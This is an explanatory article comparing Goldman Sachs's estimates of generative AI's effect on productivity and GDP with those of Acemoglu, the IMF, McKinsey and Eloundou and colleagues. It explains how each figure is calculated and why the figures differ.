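# Goldman Sachs's AI growth estimates compared with those of Acemoglu, the IMF, McKinsey and others

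## What did Goldman Sachs forecast, and how did it calculate it?

In March 2023, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, could eventually raise world GDP by 7%. A year later, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu put the gain to US GDP at about 1% over ten years.

The two figures cover different places and periods, and Goldman has since published several more that are easy to confuse. A few terms help distinguish them. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it excludes gains that come only from adding equipment. *Capital deepening* is extra investment per worker, which raises GDP beyond the gain in TFP. A *level gain* is the percentage by which GDP or productivity ends up higher than it would have been without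 AI, while a *growth boost* is the number of percentage points added to the yearly growth rate. *Exposure* is the share of tasks or jobs that AI could affect, whether or not anyone uses it for them.

Suppose a country's output would grow by 2% a year without AI, rising from 100 to 122 in ten years. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth, output reaches 128 instead, a level gain of 5%. If people work the same hours in both cases, labour productivity is also 5% higher. Of that 5%, 3 points might come from people getting more out of the same offices and machines, which is the TFP gain, and the other 2 from additional computers, which is capital deepening.

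### From tasks to jobs

Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani wrote the March 2023 report *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, leads the team and is listed first on the cover, so people usually cite it as Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues.

Briggs and Kodnani started from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up more than 900 occupations. O*NET sorts work into 39 general activities. After reviewing earlier literature on what generative AI might be used for, they judged 13 of these activities exposed to AI automation, including getting information, analysing data, scheduling work and performing administrative activities. O*NET also has a difficulty scale from 1 to 7 for each activity, and they assumed that AI could handle anything up to level 4. Under "getting information", that includes reviewing a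 budget (level 4) but not studying international tax law (level 6).

Goldman's economists estimated the share of each occupation's workload that AI could take over by averaging across its essential tasks, weighted by importance and complexity. They assumed that AI could automate none of the work in occupations where people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labour. About two-thirds of US occupations had some exposure, and in most of those AI could automate between a quarter and a half of the workload. They then weighted the occupations by employment to reach the report's central estimate that AI could automate a quarter of current US work. The share was 46% in office and administrative support, 44% in legal work and 6% in construction.

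The same calculation on European data gave 24% for the euro area. For other countries, Briggs and Kodnani adjusted for the mix of industries and assumed that AI would have no effect on farming in emerging economies, which brought the world figure down to 18%.

Raising the difficulty ceiling, which the team chose in the month that OpenAI released GPT-4, has little effect on exposure. A ceiling of level 6 lifts the exposed share of US work only from 25% to 27%, though lowering the ceiling to the easiest tasks cuts the share to 14%. The list of 13 activities and the exclusion of physical work limit the estimate more. When the team let AI combine with robotics, the share rose to 35%.

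The most quoted figure in the report is that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. The figure adds up the exposed fractions of jobs, so four people who each have a quarter of their work exposed count as one full-time job, even if all four keep their posts. It does not estimate how many people will be out of work.

Hatzius and colleagues estimated job losses separately, in a calculation they described as an illustration. They assumed that AI would probably replace a job if at least 50% of its weighted tasks were exposed, complement the worker if 10% to 49% were, and have no effect below 10%. With these cut-offs, AI would replace 7% of US jobs, complement workers in 63% and leave 30% unaffected. The 50% cut-off is a convention, and a job with 55% of its tasks exposed may well survive in altered form.

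### From jobs to growth

Briggs and Kodnani then added three effects on labour productivity. People who keep their jobs get more done, because they put at least some of the time AI saves them into other productive work. Firms that replace workers with AI get the same output from fewer hours. Most of the displaced workers find new jobs and add to output there, though they are slightly less productive than in their old jobs.

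For the first effect, the team relied on five studies of firms that had adopted AI, published between 2019 and 2022. The estimated gains in worker productivity growth ranged from 1.7 to 6.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. The studies covered older kinds of AI and firms that adopted it early, and the team conceded that it is hard to extrapolate from them to generative AI. This is weak evidence for the most important part of the calculation. When the team removed displacement, the total fell only from 1.5 points to 1.3, so most of the forecast depends on what people do with the hours they save.

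Together, the three effects would raise annual US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points for ten years, roughly doubling its recent rate of about 1.5%. The ten years begin when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, rather than on a set date. The team based this timing on the electric motor and the personal computer. In both cases, the productivity boom started some 20 years after the invention, when adoption had reached around half, and added about 1.5 points a year for a decade. These similar gains lend some support to Goldman's estimate, although they come from only two cases.

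The team also ran the calculation under other assumptions:

| Scenario | Boost to US labour productivity growth (points a year) |
|---|---|
| Much less powerful AI (tasks up to level 2) | 0.3 |
| Gains spread over 30 years | 0.5 |
| Gains spread over 20 years | 0.7 |
| Slightly less powerful AI | 0.8 |
| No workers displaced | 1.3 |
| Baseline | 1.5 |
| Slightly more powerful AI | 2.4 |
| More workers displaced | 2.4 |
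| Much more powerful AI (tasks up to level 6) | 2.9 |

The assumption about AI's capability changes the result most. Over ten years, the lowest growth boost compounds to a total gain of about 3% and the highest to about 33%. The most powerful AI in the table nearly doubles the growth boost, although it adds only 2 percentage points to the exposed share of work. Briggs and Kodnani don't explain the jump. A likely reason is that AI able to do harder tasks pushes more jobs over the 50% threshold, since the scenario with more displacement also produces a large boost.

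If adoption is slow and the gains are spread over 20 or 30 years, the yearly boost is smaller but the eventual gain is about the same. Most of Goldman's gain could then come after the period covered by a ten-year forecast such as Acemoglu's.

### Five headline numbers

Goldman's later publications give several figures based on this calculation. The gross figures count everything AI contributes, while the net figures show how much Goldman changed its own growth forecasts because of AI.

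| Figure | What it measures | Gross or net | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Eventual level gain in world GDP | Gross, direct effect only | March 2023 |
| 10–15% | Long-run level gain in world GDP | Gross | October 2023 |
| 15% | Level gain in US labour productivity and GDP after full adoption | Gross | Still in use |
| 0.1 rising to 0.4 points | Growth boost to US GDP, 2027 to 2034 | Net | October 2023 |
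| 6.1% | Level gain in US GDP by 2034 | Gross | June 2024 |

Full adoption, the end state in Goldman's forecast, means that firms use AI for all the tasks the bank expects them to automate. The 15% is the baseline scenario's gain of 1.5 points a year, added up over ten years.

Briggs and Kodnani extended their US estimate to other countries and calculated that AI would raise worldwide productivity growth by 1.4 percentage points a year over ten years. That compounds to about 15%, but on the next page they put the gain in world GDP at 7%, or almost $7 trillion a year, without explaining the difference.

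Goldman gave part of the explanation that summer. Kamel (2023) reported in *Generative AI set to boost global labour productivity in next decade* that the 7% is the direct effect, and that the gain would be closer to 13% if very few workers were permanently displaced and the capital stock grew in step with labour productivity. So the 7% seems to apply if some people never return to work and firms invest too little to equip the rest for their higher output. A rough check supports this reading. Goldman puts the US labour share of output at 62%, so making labour 15% more productive with no extra capital would raise output by about 9%. A permanent loss of 3% to 4% of all labour would reduce that gain to 7%. This is a reconstruction, and Goldman's own steps may differ.

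In October 2023 the bank replaced the 7% with a baseline of 10% to 15% for the long-run gain in world GDP, according to Cabral (2023), in *Generative AI's economic contribution likely to rise, Goldman Sachs says*. The new range assumed that AI would put nobody permanently out of work and that capital would rise to match productivity. That summer, the bank had included these conditions only in its favourable case.

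### Why the forecasts moved so little

In March 2023 the team left AI out of its regular growth forecasts because it considered AI's capability and timing too uncertain. It made a small adjustment for AI that October. Anstey reported for Bloomberg that Goldman added 0.1 percentage points to its forecast of US GDP growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034, when it expected the US economy to grow by 2.3%. The boost in 2034 was 0.3 points for the euro area and 0.2 for China.

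If the US boost rises evenly over those eight years, it averages 0.25 points a year, so US GDP in Goldman's forecast is only about 2% higher by 2034 than in the same forecast without the AI adjustment. The gap between this and the 15% could give the impression that the bank had lost faith in its own estimate.

Part of the gap is timing, because Goldman expects firms to be still some way from full adoption in 2034. The rest comes from two deductions, which Goldman Sachs explained in its summary of the October forecast. First, its forecasts already included substantial technical progress. Investment in information technology had been the main driver of productivity growth in major economies for 20 to 30 years, and some AI spending will replace that investment, so adding the whole AI gain would count some growth twice. Second, productivity growth tends to slow without a technological break.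 Research it cited suggests that TFP grows by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages. If TFP rises by one unit a year, it grows by 1% when it stands at 100 but by only 0.8% when it has reached 125. Some of AI's contribution therefore offsets a slowdown that Goldman would otherwise have forecast.

Briggs added these two deductions back in June 2024, when he compared Goldman's estimate with Acemoglu's in an article for *Gen AI*, an issue of a Goldman research series (Nathan and Grimberg 2024). He wrote that without the deductions, the path that ends at 0.4 points corresponds to a 6.1% gain in US GDP by 2034. The simple sum gives 2%, so the deductions absorb about two-thirds of the gross gain.

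The 6.1% figure may overstate the effect of AI. Briggs was right to exclude the slowdown that would have happened anyway, but the growth lost to diverted investment should be subtracted. Without AI, firms would have spent some of that money on other technology and got some growth from it. Measured against a world without AI, the level gain by 2034 should therefore lie between 2% and 6.1%. Briggs did not publish the size of each offset, so the range cannot be narrowed.

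Goldman's 6.1% gain in GDP is for 2034 and its 9% gain in productivity (9.2% in Briggs's article) is for a later, unspecified year, although Nathan and Grimberg attach both to the next decade in their introduction and interview in the same issue. Briggs obtained the 9.2% by multiplying his full-adoption estimate of 15% by the labour share of 62%. It covers only TFP, and capital deepening supplies the remaining 6 points or so. Since capital deepening adds to GDP, a 9% gain in TFP cannot go with a smaller gain in GDP at the same date.

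### What Goldman still stands by in late 2026

Goldman Sachs has kept the 15% figure each time it has restated its forecast. Briggs told an interviewer for Goldman Sachs in 2024 that the forecast had not changed, since it assumed no boost from AI before 2027. Early in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly built sophisticated models at low cost, Goldman Sachs repeated the figure, valued it at about $4.5 trillion of US GDP a year and said the effect would peak in the early 2030s. Briggs thought that cheaper models might bring adoption forward. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he and his colleague Sarah Dong were still using 15% for productivity and 25% for the share of work hours that AI could automate. The 25% estimate had not changed since March 2023, although the models had improved enormously.

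Goldman estimated in 2023 that AI would displace 7% of workers. Briggs and Dong put the figure at 6% to 7% in August 2025, within a range of 3% to 14%. By October 2026 it had risen to 9%, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3%, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Goldman assumed a 15% productivity gain in all three estimates.

Goldman calculated the 9% differently from the 50% line of 2023. Briggs explained on a Goldman Sachs podcast in mid-2026 that he had multiplied the 15% productivity gain by the historical relationship between technology-driven productivity gains and displacement. 赵 gave the ratio in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Each 1% of productivity gain has come with a cumulative loss of 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points of jobs. Multiplying that by 15 gives 7.5%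 to 9%, so Goldman's "up to 9%" is the top of the range.

Like the 300 million, this figure has been repeated without its qualifications. The headline of PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) presents it as a permanent loss, but on the podcast Briggs said 15 million people would have to change jobs over ten years. He expected the economy to create more than enough new positions for them, and unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any single year.

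Goldman's growth forecasts remain as cautious as they were in 2023. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) forecasts that US labour productivity will grow by 1.7% a year through 2029 and by 1.9% in the early 2030s. With labour force growth included, the economy would then expand by 2.3% a year, the rate Goldman forecast in 2023 for 2034. The full AI boost of 1.5 percentage points would put productivity growth near 3%. By Goldman's rule, that boost starts when about half of firms use AI. 赵 reported that in October 2026 Goldman put the share of US establishments using AI in some of their regular work at 23%.

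## What do the figures from Eloundou, the IMF and McKinsey measure?

Articles on AI and the economy often list Goldman's estimate with others that measure different things. *A new look at the economics of AI*, Walsh's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, opens with three figures. AI will affect almost 40% of jobs according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), raise world GDP by 7% according to Goldman Sachs, and add $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year according to the consulting firm McKinsey. Only Goldman's figure is a GDP forecast. The IMF's is the share of jobs that AI could affect, and McKinsey's is a sum of benefits from many kinds of AI and data analysis.

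### Eloundou: tasks that AI could speed up

In March 2023, the same month as Goldman's report, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues published *GPTs are GPTs*, which introduced a widely used measure of exposure. They took 19,265 work tasks from O*NET, the database that Goldman also used, and asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs for each task without lowering the quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

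Each task received one of three labels:

- Directly exposed: the language model alone could halve the time, for example by translating or summarising a document.
- Exposed with added software: the model alone could not, but a program built on top of it could, such as one that searches a company's own files.
- Not exposed: neither would halve the time. Repairing equipment is an example.

An exposed task may still need a person. For example, the raters' instructions list prescribing allergy medication as exposed with added software, although a doctor has to make the final decision.

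Eloundou and colleagues collected two sets of ratings, one from people and one from GPT-4, which rated every task. For the human ratings, they rated the activities that were most physical themselves and hired people with experience of judging OpenAI's models to rate the rest. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed about 81% of the time on whether a language model alone would be enough. But each side picked only about 15% of tasks, and two raters who picked that many at random would agree about 75% of the time. Agreement was much further above chance on whether a task was exposed at all, with or without added software, at 82% compared with about 50% by chance.

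A language model alone could halve the time needed for about 15% of US tasks. With added software, the share rises to 47% when people rate the tasks and 56% when GPT-4 does. Around 80% of workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half.

These two figures for workers count a task that needs added software as half exposed. In the human ratings, the share of workers with more than half their tasks exposed is 3% if such tasks count as unexposed and 49% if they count in full. The 2024 *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs* gives 1.8% and just over 46% of jobs. Most of the exposure therefore depends on software that raters had to imagine in early 2023. They also had to assume a model that could read only 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about the past year. Current models have neither limit, so the figures that include software are now the better guide to what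 AI can do.

Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when firms would adopt the technology or how many would. Their measure does not estimate productivity or separate tasks that AI takes over from tasks that it helps people do faster. If all tasks took equally long, halving the time for 15% of them would free only 7.5% of working hours, even if everyone used the technology. The researchers also expected the time saved in practice to be smaller than their ratings implied. A growth forecast also needs the share of exposed tasks that firms will find worth automating and the savings on each. Acemoglu supplied both in his 2024 forecast, which was based on these data.

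### The IMF: occupations ranked by exposure

The IMF's 40% comes from *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, a staff discussion note from January 2024. Such notes do not necessarily represent the IMF's views. In it, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) sorted whole occupations in two steps.

They first ranked occupations by exposure, using an index that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021. The index measures how far 10 applications of AI overlap with 52 human abilities, giving more weight to the abilities that matter most in each occupation. An occupation counts as highly exposed if it scores above the median.

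The second step uses an index of complementarity, which indicates whether AI is more likely to help workers in an exposed occupation or replace them. The index is based on the skills an occupation requires and its working conditions, including how critical workers' decisions are and how serious a mistake would be. This step also divides occupations at the median.

Judges, for example, are highly exposed because AI has become good at analysing text. They also score high on complementarity, since society is unlikely to let AI decide court cases unsupervised. The IMF team therefore expects AI to make judges more productive. Clerical workers are highly exposed too, but they score lower on complementarity, so AI is more likely to replace them. The complementarity score relies on the researchers' judgement about what people will accept, which can differ between countries. Where doctors are scarce,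 for instance, patients may welcome medical advice from AI.

The team applied this method to employment data from 142 countries:

| Country group | Highly exposed | AI likely to complement | AI may replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60% | 27% | 33% |
| Emerging market economies | 40% | 16% | 24% |
| Low-income countries | 26% | 8% | 18% |

Almost 40% of jobs worldwide are in occupations highly exposed to AI. In advanced economies, a little under half of the exposed jobs are in the group likely to benefit.

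Because the dividing line is the median, about half of all occupations count as highly exposed however capable AI is. The 40% is the share of workers in those occupations. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, the ranking would stay the same and so would the 40%. This makes the figure suitable for comparing countries, one of the note's main purposes, but not for estimating how much AI will add to GDP.

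The exposure figures from all three teams use different units and thresholds:

| Figure | What it counts | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman: two-thirds | US occupations | AI could do at least some of the work |
| Goldman: 25% | Current US work | The exposed part of each job, added up |
| Cazzaniga and colleagues: almost 40% | Jobs worldwide | The occupation ranks above the median for exposure |
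| Eloundou and colleagues: 47–56% | US tasks | AI with added software could halve the time |
| Eloundou and colleagues: 19% | US workers | At least half of their tasks are exposed, counting those that need added software as half |

Suppose AI could do 30% of the work in an occupation. Goldman would count the whole occupation towards the two-thirds of jobs it considers exposed to AI, but only 30% of the occupation's work towards the quarter of all work it estimates AI could do. The IMF would count either all of the occupation's workers or none, depending on how the occupation's score compares with others. The IMF's 40% and Goldman's 25% could therefore both be right, even for the same country and the same AI.

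### The IMF's simulation of output

The note also contains a simulation of output, which is more comparable to Goldman's forecast. Cazzaniga and colleagues fitted their model to the UK and ran three scenarios. In all three, they assumed that firms adopt AI to its full potential and that labour's share of national income falls by 5.5 percentage points, as it did in the UK between 1980 and 2014.

Output rises by about 10% in the first two scenarios, which differ in how strongly AI complements workers. That gain comes from capital deepening and a small increase in TFP. The third scenario adds a general boost to productivity. Output then rises by 16% and TFP by almost 4%, mostly within the first ten years.

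The 16% is not independent support for Goldman's 15%. The IMF team set the boost in the third scenario so that workers' productivity would grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster for ten years. That is Goldman's headline estimate, and the note cites Goldman's report for the evidence from firms behind it.

Goldman attributes about 9 points of its 15% gain to TFP, while the IMF team attributes less than 4 of its 16 points to it. Most of the IMF team's gain comes from extra capital, so it depends heavily on the assumption that AI will shift income from labour to capital as earlier automation did. The gain is the result of a simulation based on a set of assumptions, not an IMF growth forecast. In 2025, IMF economists separately estimated AI's effect on productivity in Europe.

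### McKinsey: business value

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023, gives several totals in trillions of dollars and a separate growth estimate. The best-known total is $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year.

McKinsey built its estimate from 63 "use cases", each of which applies generative AI to a specific business problem with a measurable result. One is writing personalised marketing emails, which could make them cheaper to produce and increase sales. McKinsey estimated what each use case would be worth if companies applied it across industries, then added up the results. About three-quarters of the total comes from customer service, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development. Banks could gain $200 billion to $340 billion a year, and retailers and makers of consumer goods $400 billion to $660 billion.

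DeepLearning.AI, an education company, converted the total to roughly 2% to 4% of world GDP in its news item *Economic Forecast*. The percentage gives a sense of scale, but it isn't a lower estimate of Goldman's 7%, which measures GDP rather than business value. The two can differ widely. If better emails win a shop customers from its competitor, the shop's revenue rises but the country's output does not. If a bank replaces call-centre staff with AI, its profits rise by roughly the wages the staff lose. GDP grows only once those people produce something elsewhere, or the bank uses the savings to provide more services.

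McKinsey's larger totals come from adding further benefits:

| Total per year | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $2.6–4.4 trillion | The 63 uses of generative AI |
| $6.1–7.9 trillion | The above, plus generative AI in the rest of people's work, with the overlap removed |
| $17.1–25.6 trillion | The above, plus $11–17.7 trillion from other AI and data analysis |

The second range happens to include the nearly $7 trillion that Goldman forecast for world GDP, but it too measures potential benefits. Walsh quoted the third range beside Goldman's 7%. Around two-thirds of that range comes from older technology, such as programs that predict demand or optimise deliveries, which Goldman's estimate was not meant to cover.

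### McKinsey: growth

McKinsey's growth estimate is the one to compare with Goldman's. McKinsey modelled when technology would be able to perform each of more than 2,100 work activities in about 850 occupations. It then allowed for the time needed to develop usable products, the cost of the technology compared with wages, and how quickly earlier technologies had spread. McKinsey estimates that generative AI would raise annual global productivity growth by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points from 2023 to 2040. The estimate assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over move to other work in which they are at least as productive as in 2022.

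Goldman's worldwide figure is 1.4 points a year for ten years. It is higher than McKinsey's partly because McKinsey started counting in 2023, when hardly any firms used generative AI, while Goldman's ten years begin only once about half of them use it. When Goldman spread its US gains over 20 or 30 years, the yearly boost fell to 0.7 or 0.5 points, close to the top of McKinsey's range.

Over the 17 years to 2040, McKinsey's range compounds to a total productivity gain of about 2% to 11%, against about 15% for Goldman. The top of that range is fairly close to Goldman's estimate, but the bottom implies that generative AI will have little effect on growth before 2040. McKinsey also expected much of the effect to come later. Technology of all kinds does not automate half of today's work activities until 2045 in its middle scenario, and until 2060 in its slowest.

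Some comparisons use a much higher McKinsey figure. Economic Policy's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of Acemoglu's study, compares Goldman's 1.5 points for the US with a McKinsey forecast of 1.5 to 3.4 points a year. The summary notes that McKinsey's range covers "AI and other automation technologies". In McKinsey's own 2023 report, the range for all automation is 0.5 to 3.4 points, and generative AI accounts for less than a fifth of the upper figure. McKinsey is therefore more cautious than Goldman about generative AI, although comparing 3.4 with 1.5 suggests the opposite.

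### McKinsey's 2025 update

In November 2025, McKinsey estimated in *Agents, robots, and us* that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours. It stressed that this was "not a forecast of job losses". Lichtenberg (2025) put the figure in the headline of *McKinsey explains why AI won't take your job*.

In 2023 McKinsey put the share at 60% to 70% of working time. That estimate was global, while the later, lower one covers only the US, so the difference does not mean that the technology became less capable.

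According to NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours*, software agents account for 44 percentage points of McKinsey's 57% and robots for the other 13. These figures are roughly comparable with Goldman's estimates of 25% of US work for generative AI and 35% with robotics included. McKinsey's shares are much higher, but they describe what is technically possible if companies reorganise their work around AI, whereas Goldman left out the harder tasks.

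McKinsey's 2025 report also has a new estimate, that AI could unlock about $2.9 trillion of economic value in the US by 2030, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Could Automate Half of US Jobs*. Goldman's 15% gain is worth about $4.5 trillion of US GDP a year, but that assumes full adoption, which the bank does not expect by 2030. McKinsey's estimate depends on companies retraining their staff and redesigning whole workflows, rather than automating one task at a time.

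## Why is Acemoglu's estimate so much lower than Goldman's?

Like Goldman, Acemoglu started from the share of work that AI could do, and their estimates of that share are close, at 20% of tasks for him and 25% for the bank. His result is far lower mainly because he expects firms to find fewer than a quarter of those tasks worth automating within ten years, and because he leaves out the new work that AI might create.

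### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) relied on Hulten's theorem, which economists use to work out how an improvement in one part of the economy affects the whole. If one activity becomes cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the percentage saved multiplied by that activity's share of GDP. For example, if an activity that makes up 4% of a country's GDP becomes 25% cheaper, TFP rises by 1%.

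The theorem works best for small changes, and Acemoglu applied it only to savings on work that people already do. He needed four numbers, which he multiplied together:

| Input | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, by share of GDP | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of these that is profitable to automate within ten years | 23% | 4.6% |
| Average saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | 1.2% |
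| Labour's share of the costs | 53.5% | 0.66% |

The final figure, 0.66%, is the gain in US TFP over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu took the 19.9% from the task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. He had expected a modest figure before he looked at the data, because many tasks in transport, manufacturing and mining require dealing with the physical world. Goldman excluded physical work too, which helps explain why the two exposure figures are so close.

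The 23% comes from a 2024 study by Svanberg, Thompson and colleagues, which looked at computer vision, software that interprets images. They estimated how much of the work computer vision could do would be profitable to automate, given the cost of the system. Acemoglu applied that share to AI in general, which makes it the least secure of his inputs. A firm often needs a vision system tailored to one job, such as spotting faulty parts on a production line, and a small firm may have too little of that work to recover the cost. A language model comes ready to use for many tasks, so the profitable share could be considerably higher.

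The date the 23% applies to is also unclear. Acemoglu describes it as the share worth automating within ten years, while Briggs labels it "cost-effective tasks today" in his comparison of the two forecasts. If Briggs's label is right, Acemoglu's estimate doesn't account for AI getting cheaper.

Acemoglu got the 27% saving by averaging two studies, one of professional writing and one of customer-service agents. He left out a third, in which programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot saved 56%. In an interview published by Nathan and Grimberg in 2024, he explained that the programming task was unusually simple and that Copilot had been trained extensively for it. Briggs calculated that including all the studies would raise the average to 36%. That would lift Acemoglu's TFP gain only from 0.66% to 0.88%, so the exclusion matters little unless other inputs change too.

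The last input, 53.5%, is labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure to AI, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. It is needed because AI reduces the cost of wages but not of the buildings and equipment workers use.

Acemoglu multiplies his inputs, so moderate changes to several of them have a large combined effect. Doubling each of the first three would raise the gain eightfold, to 5.3%. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with higher inputs and got about ten times Acemoglu's result.

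### From 0.66% to about 1% of GDP

Acemoglu then reduced his estimate to 0.53%, because the early studies tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. He expects smaller savings on hard-to-learn tasks, where the right decision depends on many details of the situation and there is no objective measure of success for AI to learn from. For example, tests can show whether a computer program works, but a manager who promotes one employee over another may never find out whether it was the right choice. The reduction has the same effect as lowering the average saving from 27% to about 22%.

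Acemoglu's estimate of 0.53% for TFP becomes roughly 0.9% for GDP when capital deepening is included, which is the source of the "about 1%" that people usually compare with Goldman's figures.

Some articles give Acemoglu's TFP estimate as 0.71%. That figure comes from the abstract of the first draft, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* quoted in April 2024. The abstract of the later version gives 0.66%, and the conclusion is the same.

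### How Goldman explains the gap

Briggs broke down the difference between the two forecasts in June 2024, in the same issue of Nathan and Grimberg. He started with Acemoglu's TFP estimate of 0.53% and replaced one assumption after another until he reached Goldman's 9.2%:

| Change to Acemoglu's assumptions | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Use Goldman's exposure of 25% instead of 19.9% | 0.3 |
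| Count all exposed tasks, not only the cost-effective ones | 4.3 |
| Use a broader set of estimates for cost savings | 0.9 |
| Add extra output from workers who keep their jobs | 0.8 |
| Add reallocation of workers and new tasks | 2.4 |
| **Total difference in TFP** | **8.7** |

Capital deepening then adds about 6 points to Goldman's 9.2%, which brings the gain in GDP to 15%.

Half of the TFP gap comes from different assumptions about the share of exposed tasks that are cost-effective to automate. That share, exposure, reallocation and new tasks together account for just over 80% of the gap. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much work firms will hand over to AI and what people will do instead, and only slightly about what AI can do.

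Goldman and Acemoglu also largely agree about investment. Goldman's GDP gain is 1.6 times its TFP gain, and Acemoglu's is 1.7 times his. Goldman gets many more percentage points from capital deepening because its TFP gain is much larger.

The breakdown is approximate. Briggs noted that the size of each contribution depends on the order in which he changes the assumptions, so he averaged the results from two orders. In Acemoglu's formula, raising the cost savings from 27% to 36% adds 0.2 points to TFP if AI automates 4.6% of tasks and 1.2 points if it automates 25%, so higher savings contribute more when he raises the share of tasks first.

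Goldman's task share also doesn't explain the whole gap. Putting its 25% into Acemoglu's formula, with his other inputs unchanged, gives a TFP gain of 3.6%. For the gain to reach 9.2%, AI would have to cut labour costs by about 69% on every automated task, more than any of the three studies found. Goldman reaches 9.2% by adding what people produce in the time they save and in the new jobs they move to.

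### How much of the gap is timing?

Briggs compared forecasts for different dates. The 9.2% applies after full adoption, which Goldman does not expect by 2034, while Acemoglu's estimate covers 2024 to 2034. A task that becomes profitable to automate in 2040 counts towards Goldman's 9.2% but not towards Acemoglu's 0.53%, even if both sides agree about the date. Some of the 4.3 points that Briggs attributes to cost-effectiveness therefore reflect Goldman's longer period.

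The closer comparison is between their forecasts of the GDP gain in 2034, which are 6.1% for Goldman and 0.9% for Acemoglu. Goldman's forecast is still almost seven times as high, but for TFP the ratio was 17. The 6.1% may be too high, which would narrow the gap further.

Over this shorter period, the number of automated tasks matters less than Briggs's breakdown suggests. Goldman's 6.1% gain by 2034 is about two-fifths of the 15% it eventually expects. If the gain rises in step with automation, AI would be doing about 10% of work tasks by then, roughly twice Acemoglu's 4.6%. On this rough calculation, the two forecasts differ more in how much the economy gains from each automated task. Each percentage point of automated tasks adds 0.6% to GDP in Goldman's forecast and 0.2% in Acemoglu's.

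Acemoglu told Nathan that he and Briggs seemed to differ more about when AI would have its effects than about its ultimate promise. He said AI could change scientific research and create new products, but few if any such changes would come within ten years. Briggs was "very sympathetic" to the argument that many exposed tasks are not worth automating yet and may not be within ten years. He also conceded that AI's benefits could come later than people commonly expect.

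### Will automation become cheaper?

Briggs expects AI to automate well over Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks because new technologies usually become much cheaper. Once a company has developed an AI application, supplying it to another user costs very little. He estimated that automating the exposed tasks could eventually save several thousand dollars per worker each year, which gives firms a strong reason to automate them.

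Acemoglu agreed that AI would improve and become cheaper but doubted that more data and computing power would make this happen quickly. He argued that training a model on twice as many Reddit posts might make it better at casual conversation without making it better at helping a customer fix a faulty video service. He also questioned where developers would find enough high-quality data, and whether a system that works by predicting the next word could ever reason as people do.

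In the same publication, Goldman's own head of global equity research, Jim Covello, doubted that AI would ever be cheap enough to automate a large share of work. He argued that costs were starting from a very high level, and that competition might not bring prices down because the chips were so complex to make.

A cheap, capable model is not enough if firms lack products that fit their work. Acemoglu made this point in a July 2026 essay, translated in 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), using the example of Dragon NaturallySpeaking. This speech-recognition program was already 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers gained little from it over the next two decades because of company takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems. The example shows that a technology can work well for years before many people benefit, but one product cannot show how quickly AI will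 spread, especially when so many companies are building on the same models.

Acemoglu also argues that widespread automation can produce only small gains. Lichtenberg (2026) reported his view in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* that machines have to be significantly cheaper or better than people to raise productivity much. If a firm replaces a $100 task with an AI service that costs $95 to run and check, the task is automated but the firm saves only 5%. Adoption figures alone therefore cannot show whether his estimate or Goldman's is more accurate.

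### Will AI create new work?

Goldman's forecast includes gains from work that did not exist before AI made it possible or worthwhile. Briggs based this on history. Information technology created jobs for web designers, software developers and digital marketers, and indirectly increased demand for workers in healthcare, education and food services. He also cited research by the economist David Autor and colleagues, who found that 60% of US workers today are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Briggs took their estimates to mean that new occupations created by technology account for more than 85% of employment growth over those 80 years.

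Acemoglu accepts the historical record but replies that such effects are "not a law of nature" and depend on which technologies companies develop and how they use them. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he asked where the new tasks from generative AI would come from and answered, "I don't think we know those yet".

In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler, July 2026), he gave the economist Tyler Cowen a historical example of his own. He said that carmakers in Japan, South Korea and to some extent Germany redesigned jobs when they introduced robots, which created many new tasks, and that American carmakers did much less of this. He and Pascual Restrepo found that wages fell for the American manual workers whose tasks the robots took over. If Acemoglu is right, similar machines can create very different amounts of new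 work.

New tasks could also add to GDP without making people better off. Acemoglu gives the example of designing algorithms to manipulate people online. Goldman would be right to count such work in a GDP forecast, but the gain would overstate the benefit to society.

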